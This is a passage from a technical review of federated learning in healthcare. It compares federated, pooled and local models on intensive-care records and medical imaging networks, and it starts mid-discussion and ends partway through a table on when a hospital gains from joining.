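If a hospital has no patients with a diagnosis, training a local last layer there makes the model less likely to predict that diagnosis. In a shared last layer, other hospitals' patients counteract this. At a glioma-only site in FeTS++, a local last layer would learn to predict glioma for every patient and miss the first meningioma. Prolonged fine-tuning can have the same effect. A hospital that joins after training has no local layers, so it must train them on its own patients or use another hospital's.

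## How accurate are intensive-care and other patient-record models trained this way?

On patient records, federated models usually score close to models trained on pooled data, and the choice of averaging method changes the result only a little. Whether federated models beat local ones is less settled, and the most careful of the studies below did not compare them.

Five of the eight studies below use one or both of two public databases, eICU and MIMIC-IV, so their results are not fully independent. eICU covers intensive-care stays at 208 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015, and MIMIC-IV covers Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

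### Early comparisons on eICU

Dang, Lan and colleagues (2022) compared six federated methods in *Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*. They trained a small neural network across 20 eICU hospitals to predict death in hospital from the first 24 hours of intensive care. The pooled model had an AUROC of 0.918, FedAvg 0.901 and the local models 0.833. FedAvg with momentum, in which the server carries over part of the previous rounds' changes, was the best federated method at 0.906. For predicting kidney injury in the next hour at 28 hospitals, the pooled model scored 0.735, FedYogi 0.732, FedAvg 0.724 and the local models 0.709.

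Federated training appears to lose little accuracy here compared with pooled training, but each method ran only once. The 95% confidence interval for FedAvg's mortality score runs from 0.882 to 0.921, which includes the pooled score. The comparison also used the last round of federated training but the best epoch of pooled training, which may have put the federated models at a disadvantage.

The large gain over local models warrants more caution because Dang and colleagues scored every method on the pooled test patients of all hospitals. If they ranked those patients by the outputs of 20 separately trained local models, differences in calibration between the models would have lowered the AUROC, even if each model ranked its own hospital's patients well.

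Rajendran, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Data heterogeneity in federated learning with Electronic Health Records*, avoided that problem by testing at each hospital separately. They used seven large eICU hospitals and predicted kidney injury and sepsis. For sepsis six hours ahead, logistic regression gave these ranges across the hospitals:

| Model | Lowest AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 0.771 | 0.834 |
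| Pooled | 0.731 | 0.800 |
| Federated | 0.833 | 0.862 |

The pooled model scored lower at its best hospital than the federated model did at its worst, which is strange because the pooled model had access to all the data the federated model learned from. Rajendran and colleagues suggest that averaging kept the federated model's weights closer to zero, which works like regularisation, a standard way to prevent overfitting. If so, ordinary regularisation might have given the pooled model the same benefit. They used one learning rate throughout and did not tune the pooled model separately, so I would not count this as evidence that federation is better than pooling.

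Their description of the hospitals is more useful. Sepsis rates ranged from 2% to 20%, and only 22 of the 254 medications in the data were used at all seven hospitals. These figures weaken Dang and colleagues' explanation that FedProx's results were weak because eICU hospitals are too similar for it to help.

### Seven methods on two federations

The October 2026 comparison by Tertulino and colleagues is the most careful of these studies. They trained the same small neural network with seven federated methods, tuned each method on validation data, and repeated everything with ten random splits of the patients. The model predicted whether a patient would die in hospital, using 11 laboratory tests from the first 24 hours and a few facts such as age, sex and route of admission.

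The Boston federation, built from MIMIC-IV, had 475,570 hospital stays across 12 care units, ranging from 875 in the smallest unit to 374,252 in the emergency department. Overall mortality was 2.35%. The 49 eICU hospitals had 99,987 stays and an overall mortality of 9.97%.

A unit or hospital needed at least 100 deaths to become a client. This threshold makes sense for comparing methods, since five deaths are hardly enough to test a model on one hospital alone. But it excluded 158 of the 207 eICU hospitals with usable data, including many of those with the least data to train their own models.

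The table gives the mean AUROC over the ten splits. FedCluster groups the clients' updates by direction and averages only the largest group, weighting each client in it equally.

| Method | 12 Boston care units | 49 eICU hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.874 | 0.813 |
| FedProx | 0.877 | 0.815 |
| SCAFFOLD | 0.886 | 0.819 |
| FedAdagrad | 0.878 | 0.812 |
| FedAdam | 0.876 | 0.810 |
| FedYogi | 0.876 | 0.810 |
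| FedCluster | 0.867 | 0.812 |
| Pooled model | 0.888 | 0.818 |

SCAFFOLD ranked first in all ten splits in both federations. On eICU it matched the pooled model, with a difference of 0.001 in SCAFFOLD's favour (confidence interval 0.000 to 0.003). In Boston it scored lower than the pooled model by 0.0015 in AUROC and by 0.011 in AUPRC (0.283 against 0.294). Federation may not have caused even this small shortfall, because the federated models gave extra weight to deaths during training and this pooled model did not. SCAFFOLD did not differ significantly from a pooled model trained with the same weighting.

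FedAvg, the method most hospitals would try first, scored 0.005 lower than the pooled model on eICU and 0.014 lower in Boston. A difference of 0.005 means that the pooled model correctly ranks five more pairs in every 1,000. Adding 11 first-day physiological variables, such as heart rate and urine output, raised SCAFFOLD's score on eICU by 0.059, from 0.819 to 0.878. A federation may therefore gain much more from agreeing on a few more shared variables than from switching methods.

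The scores also varied widely between hospitals. SCAFFOLD's AUROC ranged from 0.772 to 0.871 across the 49 hospitals, a spread about ten times the largest difference between methods. Across the Boston units, it ranged from 0.776 in the surgical intensive care unit to 0.893 on a medicine ward. The overall Boston score of 0.886 is near the top of that range, perhaps partly because it also includes pairs of patients from different units, which are easier to rank by risk.

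Tertulino and colleagues trained no purely local models. Their study therefore provides a good deal of evidence about how much performance is lost by using federated learning instead of pooling the data, but no direct evidence about whether any of the 49 hospitals would have done better with a model trained only on its own data.

### Drift correction or a better optimiser?

SCAFFOLD may have outperformed FedAvg because it corrects client drift, or because it was trained with plain gradient descent at a tuned step size while the other methods used the Adam optimiser at a fixed one. To separate these effects, Tertulino and colleagues added a control that averages models exactly as FedAvg does but uses plain gradient descent, with the step size tuned over the same range as SCAFFOLD's.

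In Boston, changing only the optimiser (the control) raised FedAvg's AUROC from 0.874 to 0.878, and adding drift correction (SCAFFOLD) raised it to 0.886. On eICU, FedAvg scored 0.813, the control 0.816 and SCAFFOLD 0.819. Based on unrounded figures, drift correction accounts for 57% to 63% of SCAFFOLD's lead over FedAvg. SCAFFOLD beat the control in all ten splits of both federations, so drift correction seems to help on real records, but only by 0.004 to 0.008.

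The control also casts doubt on the order of the methods below SCAFFOLD, whose first place is fairly secure. On eICU, FedAvg with a tuned optimiser scored higher than FedProx and all three adaptive server methods, and in Boston it tied with the best of those four. They might also have improved if their local optimisers had been tuned the same way.

Such rankings change easily, as FedProx's results show. In Dang and colleagues' kidney-injury test, it came last among the federated methods, with an AUROC of 0.691, below even the local models. In Tertulino and colleagues' test on 49 hospitals, FedProx came second of seven methods after tuning.

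### Does one dominant client explain the contrast?

The best and worst methods differed by 0.019 in Boston but by 0.009 on eICU. Tertulino and colleagues point out that the emergency department held 78.7% of the Boston stays, while no hospital held more than 5.5% of the eICU stays. They infer that dominance by one client, "rather than heterogeneity alone", makes the choice of method matter.

Two federations are not enough to establish this, because they differ in many other ways. The Boston data cover all adult admissions, most of which never involve intensive care, and deaths are about a quarter as common as in eICU. Mortality varies roughly seventyfold between the Boston units but only threefold between the eICU hospitals. The federations also differ in the amount of local training, which affects drift. The Boston emergency department took over 1,500 steps per round, whereas the largest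 eICU hospital, with 3,830 training stays in batches of 512, would have taken about 24.

The study's robustness runs allow a better test because they change the clients within each database. The last column shows the difference between the best and worst of the seven methods.

| Federation | Largest client's share | FedAvg | SCAFFOLD | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Boston units | 79% | 0.874 | 0.886 | 0.019 |
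| Emergency department split in four | 20% | 0.876 | 0.886 | 0.011 |
| Five largest Boston units only | over 75% | 0.882 | 0.889 | 0.014 |
| 49 eICU hospitals | 5.5% | 0.813 | 0.819 | 0.009 |
| 49 hospitals plus one client pooling 158 others | 39% | 0.814 | 0.815 | 0.007 |

Splitting the emergency department at random into four clients removes the dominant client while keeping the same patients and death rate. The range across methods shrinks from 0.019 to 0.011, as the dominance explanation predicts, but most of the drop comes from FedCluster, which rises from 0.867 to 0.875. FedCluster counts clients equally, so the split raised the emergency department's share from one client in twelve to four in fifteen, although it had most of the patients all along. SCAFFOLD's lead over FedAvg hardly changes, falling from 0.012 to 0.010.

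This test is limited because the four clients created by randomly splitting the emergency department closely resemble each other. No single client dominates after the split, but FedAvg still gives emergency patients 79% of the weight.

The eICU run goes against the explanation more clearly. Adding a client with 39% of all stays should have widened the range, but the range narrowed slightly, and FedProx (0.819) overtook SCAFFOLD. This may be because a client that mixes patients from 158 hospitals probably resembles the federation as a whole, so its local training would not pull the model far in the wrong direction. SCAFFOLD also kept the step size tuned for the original 49 hospitals, which may have been too large for a client that takes many more steps.

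When only the five largest Boston units are included, SCAFFOLD's lead over FedAvg drops from 0.012 to 0.007. The emergency department still dominates this run, but the intensive care units, which have much higher mortality, are excluded. The drop points towards heterogeneity as a reason for SCAFFOLD's lead, but the test patients changed as well, so this is suggestive at best.

Having a dominant client therefore does not seem to be enough on its own to favor SCAFFOLD. Tertulino and colleagues also describe a client that is both "dominant and distinct", which fits these runs better. A federation with one very large hospital has more reason to try SCAFFOLD if that hospital's patients differ from those at the other hospitals.

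### Weaning patients from ventilators

Sheikhalishahi, Kaspar and colleagues (2026) obtained a less favourable result in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning for Predicting Successful Mechanical Ventilation Weaning*. They used eICU, MIMIC-IV and records from university hospitals in Augsburg, Bern and Amsterdam, and treated each database as one client. The model predicted whether a patient would tolerate a reduction in PEEP, the pressure a ventilator keeps in the lungs at the end of a breath. A reduction counted as successful if the pressure did not have to go up again later in the stay.

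The data covered 24,521 patients and 223,277 reductions, with 39 variables recorded over the preceding 24 hours. Success rates ranged from 18% in Bern to 46% in Boston. Bern supplied 57% of the reductions, largely because its automated monitoring records values every few minutes.

The abstract gives an AUROC of 0.81 for the pooled model and 0.74 for the federated one, which suggests a cost of 0.07. But the two numbers measure different things. The 0.81 comes from ranking all five databases' test patients together, while the 0.74 is the average of five separate scores. The results for each database allow a fair comparison:

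| Database | Local | Federated | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| MIMIC-IV (Boston) | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Augsburg | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Bern | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Amsterdam | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

On average, the federated model performed about 0.03 worse than the pooled model, less than half the gap the abstract implies. That gap is still larger than in the Tertulino study, and the federated model also performed worse than the local model everywhere.

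The pooled model never beat a local model either. Each client already had between 1,783 and 10,040 patients, and adding data from the other databases did not help with this task. Since training on the full pooled records brought no gain, federated training could hardly have brought one. That does not explain why the federated model did worse than both the pooled and local models.

One likely reason is the way the server combined the models. The study used XGBoost, which builds a prediction from many decision trees, each new tree correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Trees have no common list of weights to average, so in each round every client grew nine new trees and the server added them all to the shared model. All five clients corrected the same model at the same time, without access to each other's new trees. Augsburg also contributed as many trees as Bern, although it had 4% of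 the reductions and Bern had 57%.

Sheikhalishahi and colleagues tested only this one federated set-up and warn against generalising from it. I agree. The result is a good reason to distrust this way of combining trees when clients are large and differ from one another, but it is weak evidence about FedAvg or SCAFFOLD.

### Surgery and COVID-19

Evidence from outside these databases is mostly more favourable to federation. *Federated Learning with Multi-Partner OneFlorida+ Consortium Data for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications* (Ren, Vemuri and colleagues, 2026) used data from 494,163 major operations at five Florida healthcare institutions. Three institutions trained the models, and the other two were used only for testing. The models used information from before surgery to predict intensive-care admission, mechanical ventilation, kidney injury and death in hospital.

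Label skew was large, with 15% of operations in one institution's training data leading to intensive care, compared with 2% at another. SCAFFOLD was the best federated method overall, and its AUROC and AUPRC were comparable to or better than the pooled model's for every outcome at every site. It also performed about as well as, or better than, the best local model at each site.

At the three training institutions, Ren and colleagues tested on later operations than those used for training, which reflects how a hospital would use a model better than a random split does. At one institution, the share of patients needing intensive care rose considerably, from 15% in the training period to 25% in the test period.

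The results at the two outside institutions are harder to interpret. SCAFFOLD's AUROC for death was 0.97, but only 11 patients died in 13,738 operations. For kidney injury, which affected 287 patients, its AUROC was 0.73, while a federated version of XGBoost reached 0.82. Tree-based models can therefore work well in federated learning, and the type of model may matter more at a new hospital than the method of averaging.

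Distributed cross-learning, or D-CLEF, is a different way to train models while keeping records on site. *Distributed cross-learning for equitable federated models* (2025) tested it on data from more than 15,000 COVID-19 patients at five University of California medical centres, surgical records from San Diego and heart-disease data from Edinburgh. D-CLEF can handle horizontally separated data, where each hospital holds complete records for different patients, as in all the studies above. It can also handle vertically separated data, where institutions hold different parts of the same patients' records, such as laboratory results in one place and diagnoses in another.

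D-CLEF performed close to pooled training, better than models trained at one site and about as well as other federated methods, but it needed more time for synchronisation. Hospitals that hold complete records therefore have little reason to choose it over the other federated methods for its accuracy. The results add some support for the general pattern because they come from different hospitals and a different algorithm.

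How much federation improves on local training depends partly on the kind of model. *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) used data from 17,022 patients at 21 Brazilian hospitals. Federation raised the average AUROC by 0.060 for a neural network and 0.053 for a random forest, but by only 0.002 for logistic regression. A simple model needs fewer patients, so a small hospital can train a reasonable one alone. A study that compares federation only with local neural networks may therefore overstate the benefit, because a hospital that does not join could use a simpler model.

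### When pooling itself adds little

Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026), in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, tried a much larger kind of model on 122,251 intensive-care stays from three health systems: the University of Chicago, Northwestern Medicine and the Boston hospital. They turned each stay into a sequence of events, such as laboratory results or transfers, and trained a model with 76.9 million weights to predict the next event. Each health system then used the model's internal summary of a patient's first 24 hours to train its own simple classifiers for 12 outcomes, including death and the need for ventilation.

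FedAvg came close to pooled training, and most of the improvement came within five to ten rounds. FedAdam did substantially worse. But with longer training, local models averaged an AUROC of 0.810 and the pooled model 0.816, so even perfect federation could have added only about 0.006. Local models became competitive once a hospital had roughly 3,000 training cases.

Moving a finished model to another health system reduced its performance by more than that. The local models' average score fell from 0.810 to 0.785 when Burkhart and colleagues tested them at other health systems, and a conventional tree-based model's average fell from 0.793 to 0.715. A hospital without enough data of its own might therefore gain from a federated model even though the large hospitals that helped train it gain very little.

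### How much accuracy does federation cost?

The best estimate is that neural networks on patient records lose between zero and 0.02 AUROC when trained by federated learning instead of on pooled data. FedAvg lost 0.005 to 0.017 in the mortality comparisons, and well-tuned SCAFFOLD lost almost nothing. The loss can reach 0.05 at a single site when the method of combining models suits the data badly, as in the ventilator study.

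The low figures come from favourable conditions. Every client in the Tertulino study had at least 100 deaths, and normally all of them took part in every round. When only 20% of the eICU hospitals took part in each round, SCAFFOLD's AUROC fell from 0.819 to 0.813, and its lead over FedAvg halved. The researchers also tuned the methods on a validation set pooled from all clients, and a real federation would need a secure substitute for that set.

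Shared definitions also matter. Burkhart and colleagues had clinical experts map all three systems' records to a common format before training, and the ventilator study also converted its five databases to a common format. Even so, albumin was missing from 42% of the Boston ventilator data and 99% of the eICU data. Hospitals that cannot agree on what to record or how to code it could lose more accuracy from that disagreement than from federated averaging.

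## How accurate are diagnostic imaging models trained this way?

Results vary more for medical images than for patient records. When researchers divide one image collection among simulated clients, FedAvg's AUROC is mostly within 0.03 of the comparison model's, but severe label skew widened the gap to 0.08 in one test. At six real skin-imaging centres, FedAvg did worse than local training at five, and at one of those five it also did worse than a model that always gives the same diagnosis. Networks of working hospitals have reported better results, though often against weak comparators.

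### How researchers set the skew

To study label skew in a controlled way, researchers usually create a synthetic partition. Chhetri, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *Med-MMFL*, describe the standard recipe, which uses a Dirichlet distribution. This distribution produces random lists of shares that add up to 1. For each diagnosis c, the researchers draw a list with one share for each of the N clients:

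(p_(c,1), …, p_(c,N)) ~ Dirichlet(α, …, α)

Client k then receives the fraction p_(c,k) of all images with diagnosis c. The fractions are drawn separately for each diagnosis, so one client may get most of the pneumonia images and hardly any images of collapsed lungs.

The parameter α controls how uneven the shares are. The average share is always 1/N, and the standard deviation around it is

√[ (1/N)(1 − 1/N) / (Nα + 1) ]

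With ten clients, each gets 10% of the cases of a given diagnosis on average. The table shows how much that share varies and how often a client gets almost none of the cases.

| α | Standard deviation of the share | Chance of receiving under 1% of the cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 percentage point | almost 0 |
| 1 | 9 points | 9% |
| 0.5 | 12 points | 23% |
| 0.1 | 21 points | 62% |

At α = 100 the clients are nearly identical, while at α = 0.1 most clients have almost no cases of any one diagnosis. The formula also includes the number of clients, N, so the skew at α = 0.1 differs slightly between six clients and ten.

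Changing α also changes the sizes of the clients, because a client that receives large shares of the common diagnoses ends up with more data. A Dirichlet experiment therefore usually tests label skew and quantity skew together.

A chest X-ray can show several findings, but each image can go to only one client. Chhetri and colleagues allocate the images for each finding separately, and an image with more than one finding stays with the client it was assigned to last. The final partition can therefore be more or less skewed than α alone would suggest.

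### Accuracy at mild and severe skew

Peng and colleagues tested their method with a fixed last layer on two collections of medical images. ChestX-ray14 has chest X-rays labelled with 14 diseases, and DermaMNIST has skin lesions with seven diagnoses. They divided each collection among ten clients, with α = 0.5 for mild skew and α = 0.1 for severe skew. They also limited each client to at most 7 of the 14 chest diseases or 5 of the 7 skin diagnoses.

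Donà, Brunner and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Secure Federated Learning via Information-Theoretically Secure Key Distribution*, focused mainly on protecting model updates with quantum keys, but they also compared two ways of splitting ChestX-ray14 among six clients. An even split gave each client about 14,400 images, while a Dirichlet split at α = 0.1 gave each between 7,100 and 23,000.

The table gives FedAvg's AUROC, calculated for each diagnosis and then averaged.

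| Images | Comparison model | FedAvg, α = 0.5 | FedAvg, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions (Peng and colleagues) | 0.918 (pooled) | 0.897 | 0.839 |
| Chest X-rays (Peng and colleagues) | 0.717 (pooled) | 0.690 | 0.691 |
| Chest X-rays (Donà and colleagues) | 0.745 (FedAvg, even split) | not tested | 0.736 |

Severe skew substantially hurt performance on the skin images, and AUROC understates the harm. Peng and colleagues also report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which depends on the threshold for a positive diagnosis. Averaged over diagnoses, F1 was 64% for the pooled model, 55% for FedAvg at mild skew and 43% at severe skew. At severe skew, a network without any of their additions had an F1 of 1% for one diagnosis, making it useless for detecting that disease.

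With all the additions, F1 for that diagnosis rose to 36%. The method's overall AUROC at severe skew was 0.863, so it recovered about 30% of the gap between FedAvg and the pooled model. (The skin images were rather artificial. Peng and colleagues combined several lesions into one picture so that each picture could have more than one label.)

Lowering α barely changed the result on the chest X-rays. One likely reason is that even in the mild setting, every client was already missing at least half the diseases, so a lower α could remove fewer. Peng and colleagues also divided the images with no disease, which made up 57% of the training set, evenly among the clients, so every client had plenty of normal X-rays to learn from.

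Donà and colleagues found that severe skew caused a loss of 0.009. Training only the last part of the network, which they did to keep the messages small, caused a larger loss of 0.017. Freezing the earlier layers may also have made the skew less harmful, because frozen layers cannot drift.

These scores are comparable only within a study. Peng and colleagues' model, trained on pooled data, scored 0.717 on ChestX-ray14, lower than the score of Donà and colleagues' federated model at severe skew. The two studies used different networks and training settings, which evidently affected the scores more than pooling the data did.

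SCAFFOLD, the best method in the large comparison on patient records, scored only 0.675 on the chest X-rays at severe skew, below FedAvg. But Peng and colleagues trained all methods with AdamW, a variant of Adam, the optimiser that made SCAFFOLD collapse on the Boston hospital data, so the result is weak evidence that SCAFFOLD would do badly with a suitable optimiser.

### What artificial partitions leave out

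A Dirichlet split makes clients differ mainly in diagnosis rates and size. It assigns images with the same diagnosis to clients at random, so the distribution of images given a diagnosis, P(x | y), is the same at every client. Logit adjustment relies on that assumption, so a Dirichlet experiment tests the method under ideal conditions.

*The potential of federated learning for self-configuring medical object detection* (Rashidi, Bounias and colleagues, 2024) directly compared the effects of labels and scanners. The researchers divided a collection of lung CT scans among three simulated hospitals and trained a model to find nodules. In one version, the hospitals had similar scanners, but the first received about 67% of the malignant cases and 7% of the benign ones, while the third received the reverse. In another, the hospitals had scanners from different manufacturers.

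FedAvg performed worse on the validation scans with either uneven split than with an even one, and the drop was larger when the manufacturers differed. On the separate test scans, however, it did about as well with either uneven split as with the even one, or better. The manufacturer split also made the hospitals unequal in size, so scanners may not account for the whole drop in validation performance. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to use label skew to represent every difference between hospitals.

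*Benchmark Evaluation of Federated Learning on Multi-organ Images* (Mao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 methods and 22 image datasets. It has separate tests for differences in disease, imaging device and type of image, which should make it easier to see which one causes a method to fail.

Artificial partitions also tend to hide what happens at each client. The studies by Peng and colleagues and by Donà and colleagues each scored one shared model on a common test set, which measures performance for an average patient in the collection. The model could perform very differently for a client with mostly rare diseases. Peng and colleagues compared FedAvg with a pooled model, and Donà and colleagues compared it with an even split. Neither comparison shows whether a hospital would have done better training alone.

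### Six real skin-imaging centres

Fed-ISIC, the naturally partitioned skin-lesion collection introduced earlier, contains 23,235 magnified photographs with eight possible diagnoses. In November 2026, Leclercq and colleagues published results for each of the six centres, averaged over five training runs.

The table compares local training, FedAvg and PAFP-alt, the best version of the paper's method. In PAFP-alt, each centre keeps a few local layers that bring its image features closer to the average across the federation. The last three columns give balanced accuracy as percentages.

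| Centre | Images | Diagnoses present | Most common diagnosis | Local | FedAvg | PAFP-alt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,413 | 8 | 34% | 80.2 | 80.0 | 76.5 |
| 2 | 3,954 | 6 | 94% | 75.5 | 55.9 | 71.9 |
| 3 | 3,359 | 8 | 55% | 70.7 | 67.1 | 64.4 |
| 4 | 2,258 | 8 | 36% | 70.2 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| 5 | 814 | 3 | 53% | 64.2 | 23.6 | 63.6 |
| 6 | 437 | 6 | 79% | 35.7 | 55.6 | 62.6 |
| Average over centres | | | | 66.1 | 56.6 | 67.5 |
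| Average over images | | | | 75.6 | 69.4 | 72.3 |

The most common diagnosis is the same at all six centres, but the mix of other diagnoses differs greatly. The scores are for each centre's own copy of the model after its last round of local training, not for the averaged model. This gives even FedAvg a little personalisation, but it still did worse than local training alone at five of the six centres.

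FedAvg's balanced accuracy of 24% at centre 5 is below the 33% that a model would get by giving every patient the same one of the centre's three diagnoses. The calculation cannot have counted the five absent diagnoses as failures, because then no model could have scored above 37.5%, and local training reached 64%. FedAvg must have systematically mixed up the three diagnoses or predicted diagnoses that do not occur at the centre.

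Leclercq and colleagues do not explain this result. Brief local training may have contributed. One pass over centre 5's images takes at most 13 steps, compared with up to 194 at centre 1, so centre 5 has little opportunity to correct a shared model that suits it badly.

In another experiment, they trained only the last two blocks and added none of their new local layers, and centre 5 scored 59.7%. Most of the recovery from 24% to 64% therefore seems to come from leaving the earlier layers of the network as they were. The comparison does not include FedBN's local normalisation layers, which would have been useful to test as well.

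Federation helped a lot at centre 6. Local training scored 36%, compared with 56% for FedAvg and 63% for PAFP-alt. The centre has only 437 images, too few for a model trained on them alone to learn the rarer diagnoses.

But the size of that gain is uncertain. Four of centre 6's six diagnoses together account for less than 5% of its images, or about 21, and only some of those can be in the test set, so a few images can move the balanced accuracy by many points. The standard version of PAFP, which trains the local and shared layers together, averaged 53% at this centre, with a standard deviation of 14 points between runs.

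PAFP-alt also has a higher average than local training only because of centre 6. It scored 0.6 to 6.3 points lower than local training at each of the other five centres. Across those five, local training would average 72.1% and PAFP-alt 68.5%.

Even with centre 6, PAFP-alt's lead is only 1.5 points, and the averages have a standard deviation of 1.4 to 1.9 points between runs. The result also depends on how often the centres update their local layers. Updating them every tenth round gave the 67.5%, but every second round gave 65.3% and every fiftieth gave 63.1%, both below local training. If Leclercq and colleagues chose the interval after seeing these scores, that choice alone could explain the lead.

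Their main claims compare federated methods with each other, and they include local training only as a reference. The improvement over other federated methods is much clearer, since the best existing one they tested averaged 61.8% over centres. When every image counts equally, though, local training beats every federated method in the study, the best of which, standard PAFP, reaches 73.0%. A reader who looks only at the federated rows of their results could easily miss this and conclude that the centres should join.

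Local training probably works so well here because every model started from a network already trained on everyday photographs. Such a network can recognise edges, colours and textures, so a centre with a few thousand images gains less from the other centres' data. In the patient-record studies, large hospitals and simple models also gained little from federation.

### Networks of working hospitals

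Fed-ISIC uses public images and separates the centres' data only in software. Several networks have instead trained models at the hospitals, on private data, which is much harder to organise.

*Federated Learning used for predicting outcomes in SARS-COV-2 patients* (2021) describes one of the best-known early networks, in which 20 institutes trained a model called EXAM to predict how much oxygen COVID-19 patients would need. The model combined chest X-rays with vital signs and laboratory results. Its average AUROC was over 0.92, a reported 16% improvement over local models. If that percentage is relative, the local models averaged about 0.79.

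EXAM also improved "generalisability" by 38% over the local models. That is encouraging for a hospital that wants to use a model trained elsewhere, but it does not mean that predictions improved for every participating hospital's own patients. Because the model used three kinds of data, the improvement cannot be attributed to the X-rays alone.

The FeTS initiative, which later organised the brain-tumour competition described at the start, ran a much larger federation. In *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) trained a model on MRI scans of 6,314 patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, at 71 sites on six continents. The model outlines three regions rather than diagnosing the tumour: the part that takes up contrast dye, the core that a surgeon would remove, and the whole tumour including the surrounding swelling.

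Pati and colleagues measured the overlap with experts' outlines using the Dice score:

Dice = 2 × shared volume / (model's volume + expert's volume)

If the model and the expert each mark 10 ml and agree on 8 ml, the score is 16/20 = 0.8. A starting model trained on public data scored 0.63, 0.62 and 0.75 for the three regions on the sites' own validation patients. The federated model improved these scores by 27%, 33% and 16%, to roughly 0.80, 0.82 and 0.87. (The 16% for the whole tumour is from the results section; the abstract gives 23%.) At six sites that took no part in training, the improvements were 15%, 27% and 16%.

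These are large gains, but the starting model had learned from only 231 patients. The comparison mostly shows that more data helps, and pooling the scans might have helped just as much. Two further comparisons are more informative:

- An intermediate federated model, trained on 2,471 patients at 35 sites, was not significantly worse than the final one on 154 patients from outside the federation. More than doubling the number of patients therefore brought little further improvement.
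- Four large sites, each with over 200 patients, trained separate models, and the researchers combined the predictions. The final federated model was not significantly better than this combination for any region, although for the whole tumour it came close (p = 0.06).

Pati and colleagues interpret the second result as a sign that even large sites can benefit from collaboration. But combining four finished models is also collaboration, and it needs far less coordination than many rounds of training at 71 sites. The test also does not show how each large site's model performed on that site's own patients.

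The study also shows that bad data can be hard to notice. Site 48, one of the participants, supplied faulty tumour outlines. The federation's average score barely fell, so nobody caught the subtler errors during training. The researchers found them afterwards by looking for sites with unusually low scores. Those low scores do not measure how well the model worked for Site 48's patients, because the outlines used for checking were probably faulty too.

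Medical imaging contests typically use small, curated test sets from a few centres, as *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (2025) notes. This is partly why the initiative has since turned to competitions. A review, *Validation of open-source deep learning segmentation tools for automated glioma volumetry* (2026), reports that the best of six teams in the 2024 round reached Dice scores of 0.73 to 0.76. These scores are lower than in 2022, but the competition drew on a dataset with 1,251 training cases, so the drop is not a sign that the technology has got worse.

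### The German radiology network

The RACOON network connects all 38 German university hospitals. In *Real-world federated learning in radiology*, Bujotzek, Akünal and colleagues (2024) trained a model at six of them to outline three abnormalities on lung CT scans: consolidation, ground-glass opacity (a hazy area) and fluid around the lung. The server gave all six hospitals equal weight, regardless of size.

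This study had better comparators than FeTS. It tested the federated model against each hospital's local model and against an ensemble that averaged the local models' predictions. Combining the federated model with the hospital's own local model gave the best average rank in all three experiments with participating hospitals. Hospitals with weak local models tended to gain the most, much like centre 6 in Fed-ISIC.

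The advantage of taking part was nevertheless small in one important comparison. At the three hospitals whose radiologists had drawn the outlines by hand, the combined model had an average Dice score of 0.47 (confidence interval 0.43 to 0.52). Bujotzek and colleagues then repeated the training without the hospital under test. When that hospital combined the others' finished model with its own, the average was 0.46 (0.41 to 0.50). The intervals overlap almost completely, so most of the benefit seems to have been available without joining. When an excluded hospital used the others' model alone, the average was 0.42.

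Adding more hospitals could make the model worse. At three hospitals, radiologists corrected outlines drawn by an existing model instead of drawing their own by hand. The corrected outlines contained more separate fragments than the hand-drawn ones, so the federated model was learning two styles of labelling. Using a Dirichlet split of one carefully labelled collection to simulate separate hospitals would not reveal this problem.

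The Dice scores also ignore cases where a particular abnormality was absent, and every scan in Bujotzek and colleagues' study had some abnormality. The model therefore lost no points for marking fluid around a healthy lung, an error that matters in diagnosis. The main article reports averages and rankings across the hospitals, so it is hard to judge how much any one hospital gained.

Running the network also took a lot of work. Training crashed when hospitals went offline or ran their nightly backups, and hospitals with fast computers had to wait for slow ones. Simulations usually leave out these interruptions.

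### Accuracy and patient care

More recent work applies federated learning to radiotherapy. idw's *Föderiertes Lernen* (2026), a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, describes federated models that generate synthetic CT images of the head and neck from other scans. The researchers showed that clinics could train such models without exchanging patient data. One of them, Ciro Benito Raggio, says the synthetic images could in future replace some CT scans and so reduce patients' radiation exposure, though this benefit has not been measured.

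In their main results, FeTS and RACOON compared the models' outlines with those of experts, and EXAM compared its predictions with the oxygen patients later needed. These results do not measure patient care. A surgeon cannot tell from a Dice score of 0.82 for a tumour core whether using the model would change an operation, or whether the patient would live longer. To find that out, researchers would have to compare patients treated with and without the model's help.

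## Which hospitals gain from joining, and which lose?

Hospitals with few patients, and especially few cases of the outcome, usually gain from joining a federation, while those with plenty of cases gain little. Some hospitals lose, particularly if their patients are unusual and they are too small to influence the shared model much. Gain here means the federated model's performance on a hospital's own test patients minus that of a model the hospital trained alone.

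### The trade-off

A model trained on few patients is inaccurate partly by chance, since another sample from the same hospital would have produced a different model. Training on other hospitals' patients as well reduces this error, but it adds a new one if the same findings mean something different at those hospitals.

Suppose a hospital with n patients wants to estimate a single number, such as how strongly a laboratory value predicts death. If it works alone, its expected squared error is σ²/n, where σ² measures how much individual patients vary. The other hospitals have m patients between them, and the true number there differs by d. Weighting by patients, as FedAvg does, gives an expected squared error of

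σ²/(n + m) + [m/(n + m)]² · d²

The left term is the chance error, which is now smaller because it rests on all n + m patients. The right term is the error from the difference between hospitals. Joining pays if

d² < σ² · (1/n + 1/m)

The table gives the errors, multiplied by 1,000, for σ = 1, d = 0.1 and m = 10,000. The last column assumes that the hospital can mix its own estimate with the others' in the ideal proportion.

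| Patients at the hospital | Training alone | Joining | Using the others' model without joining | Ideal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 10.1 | 6.7 |
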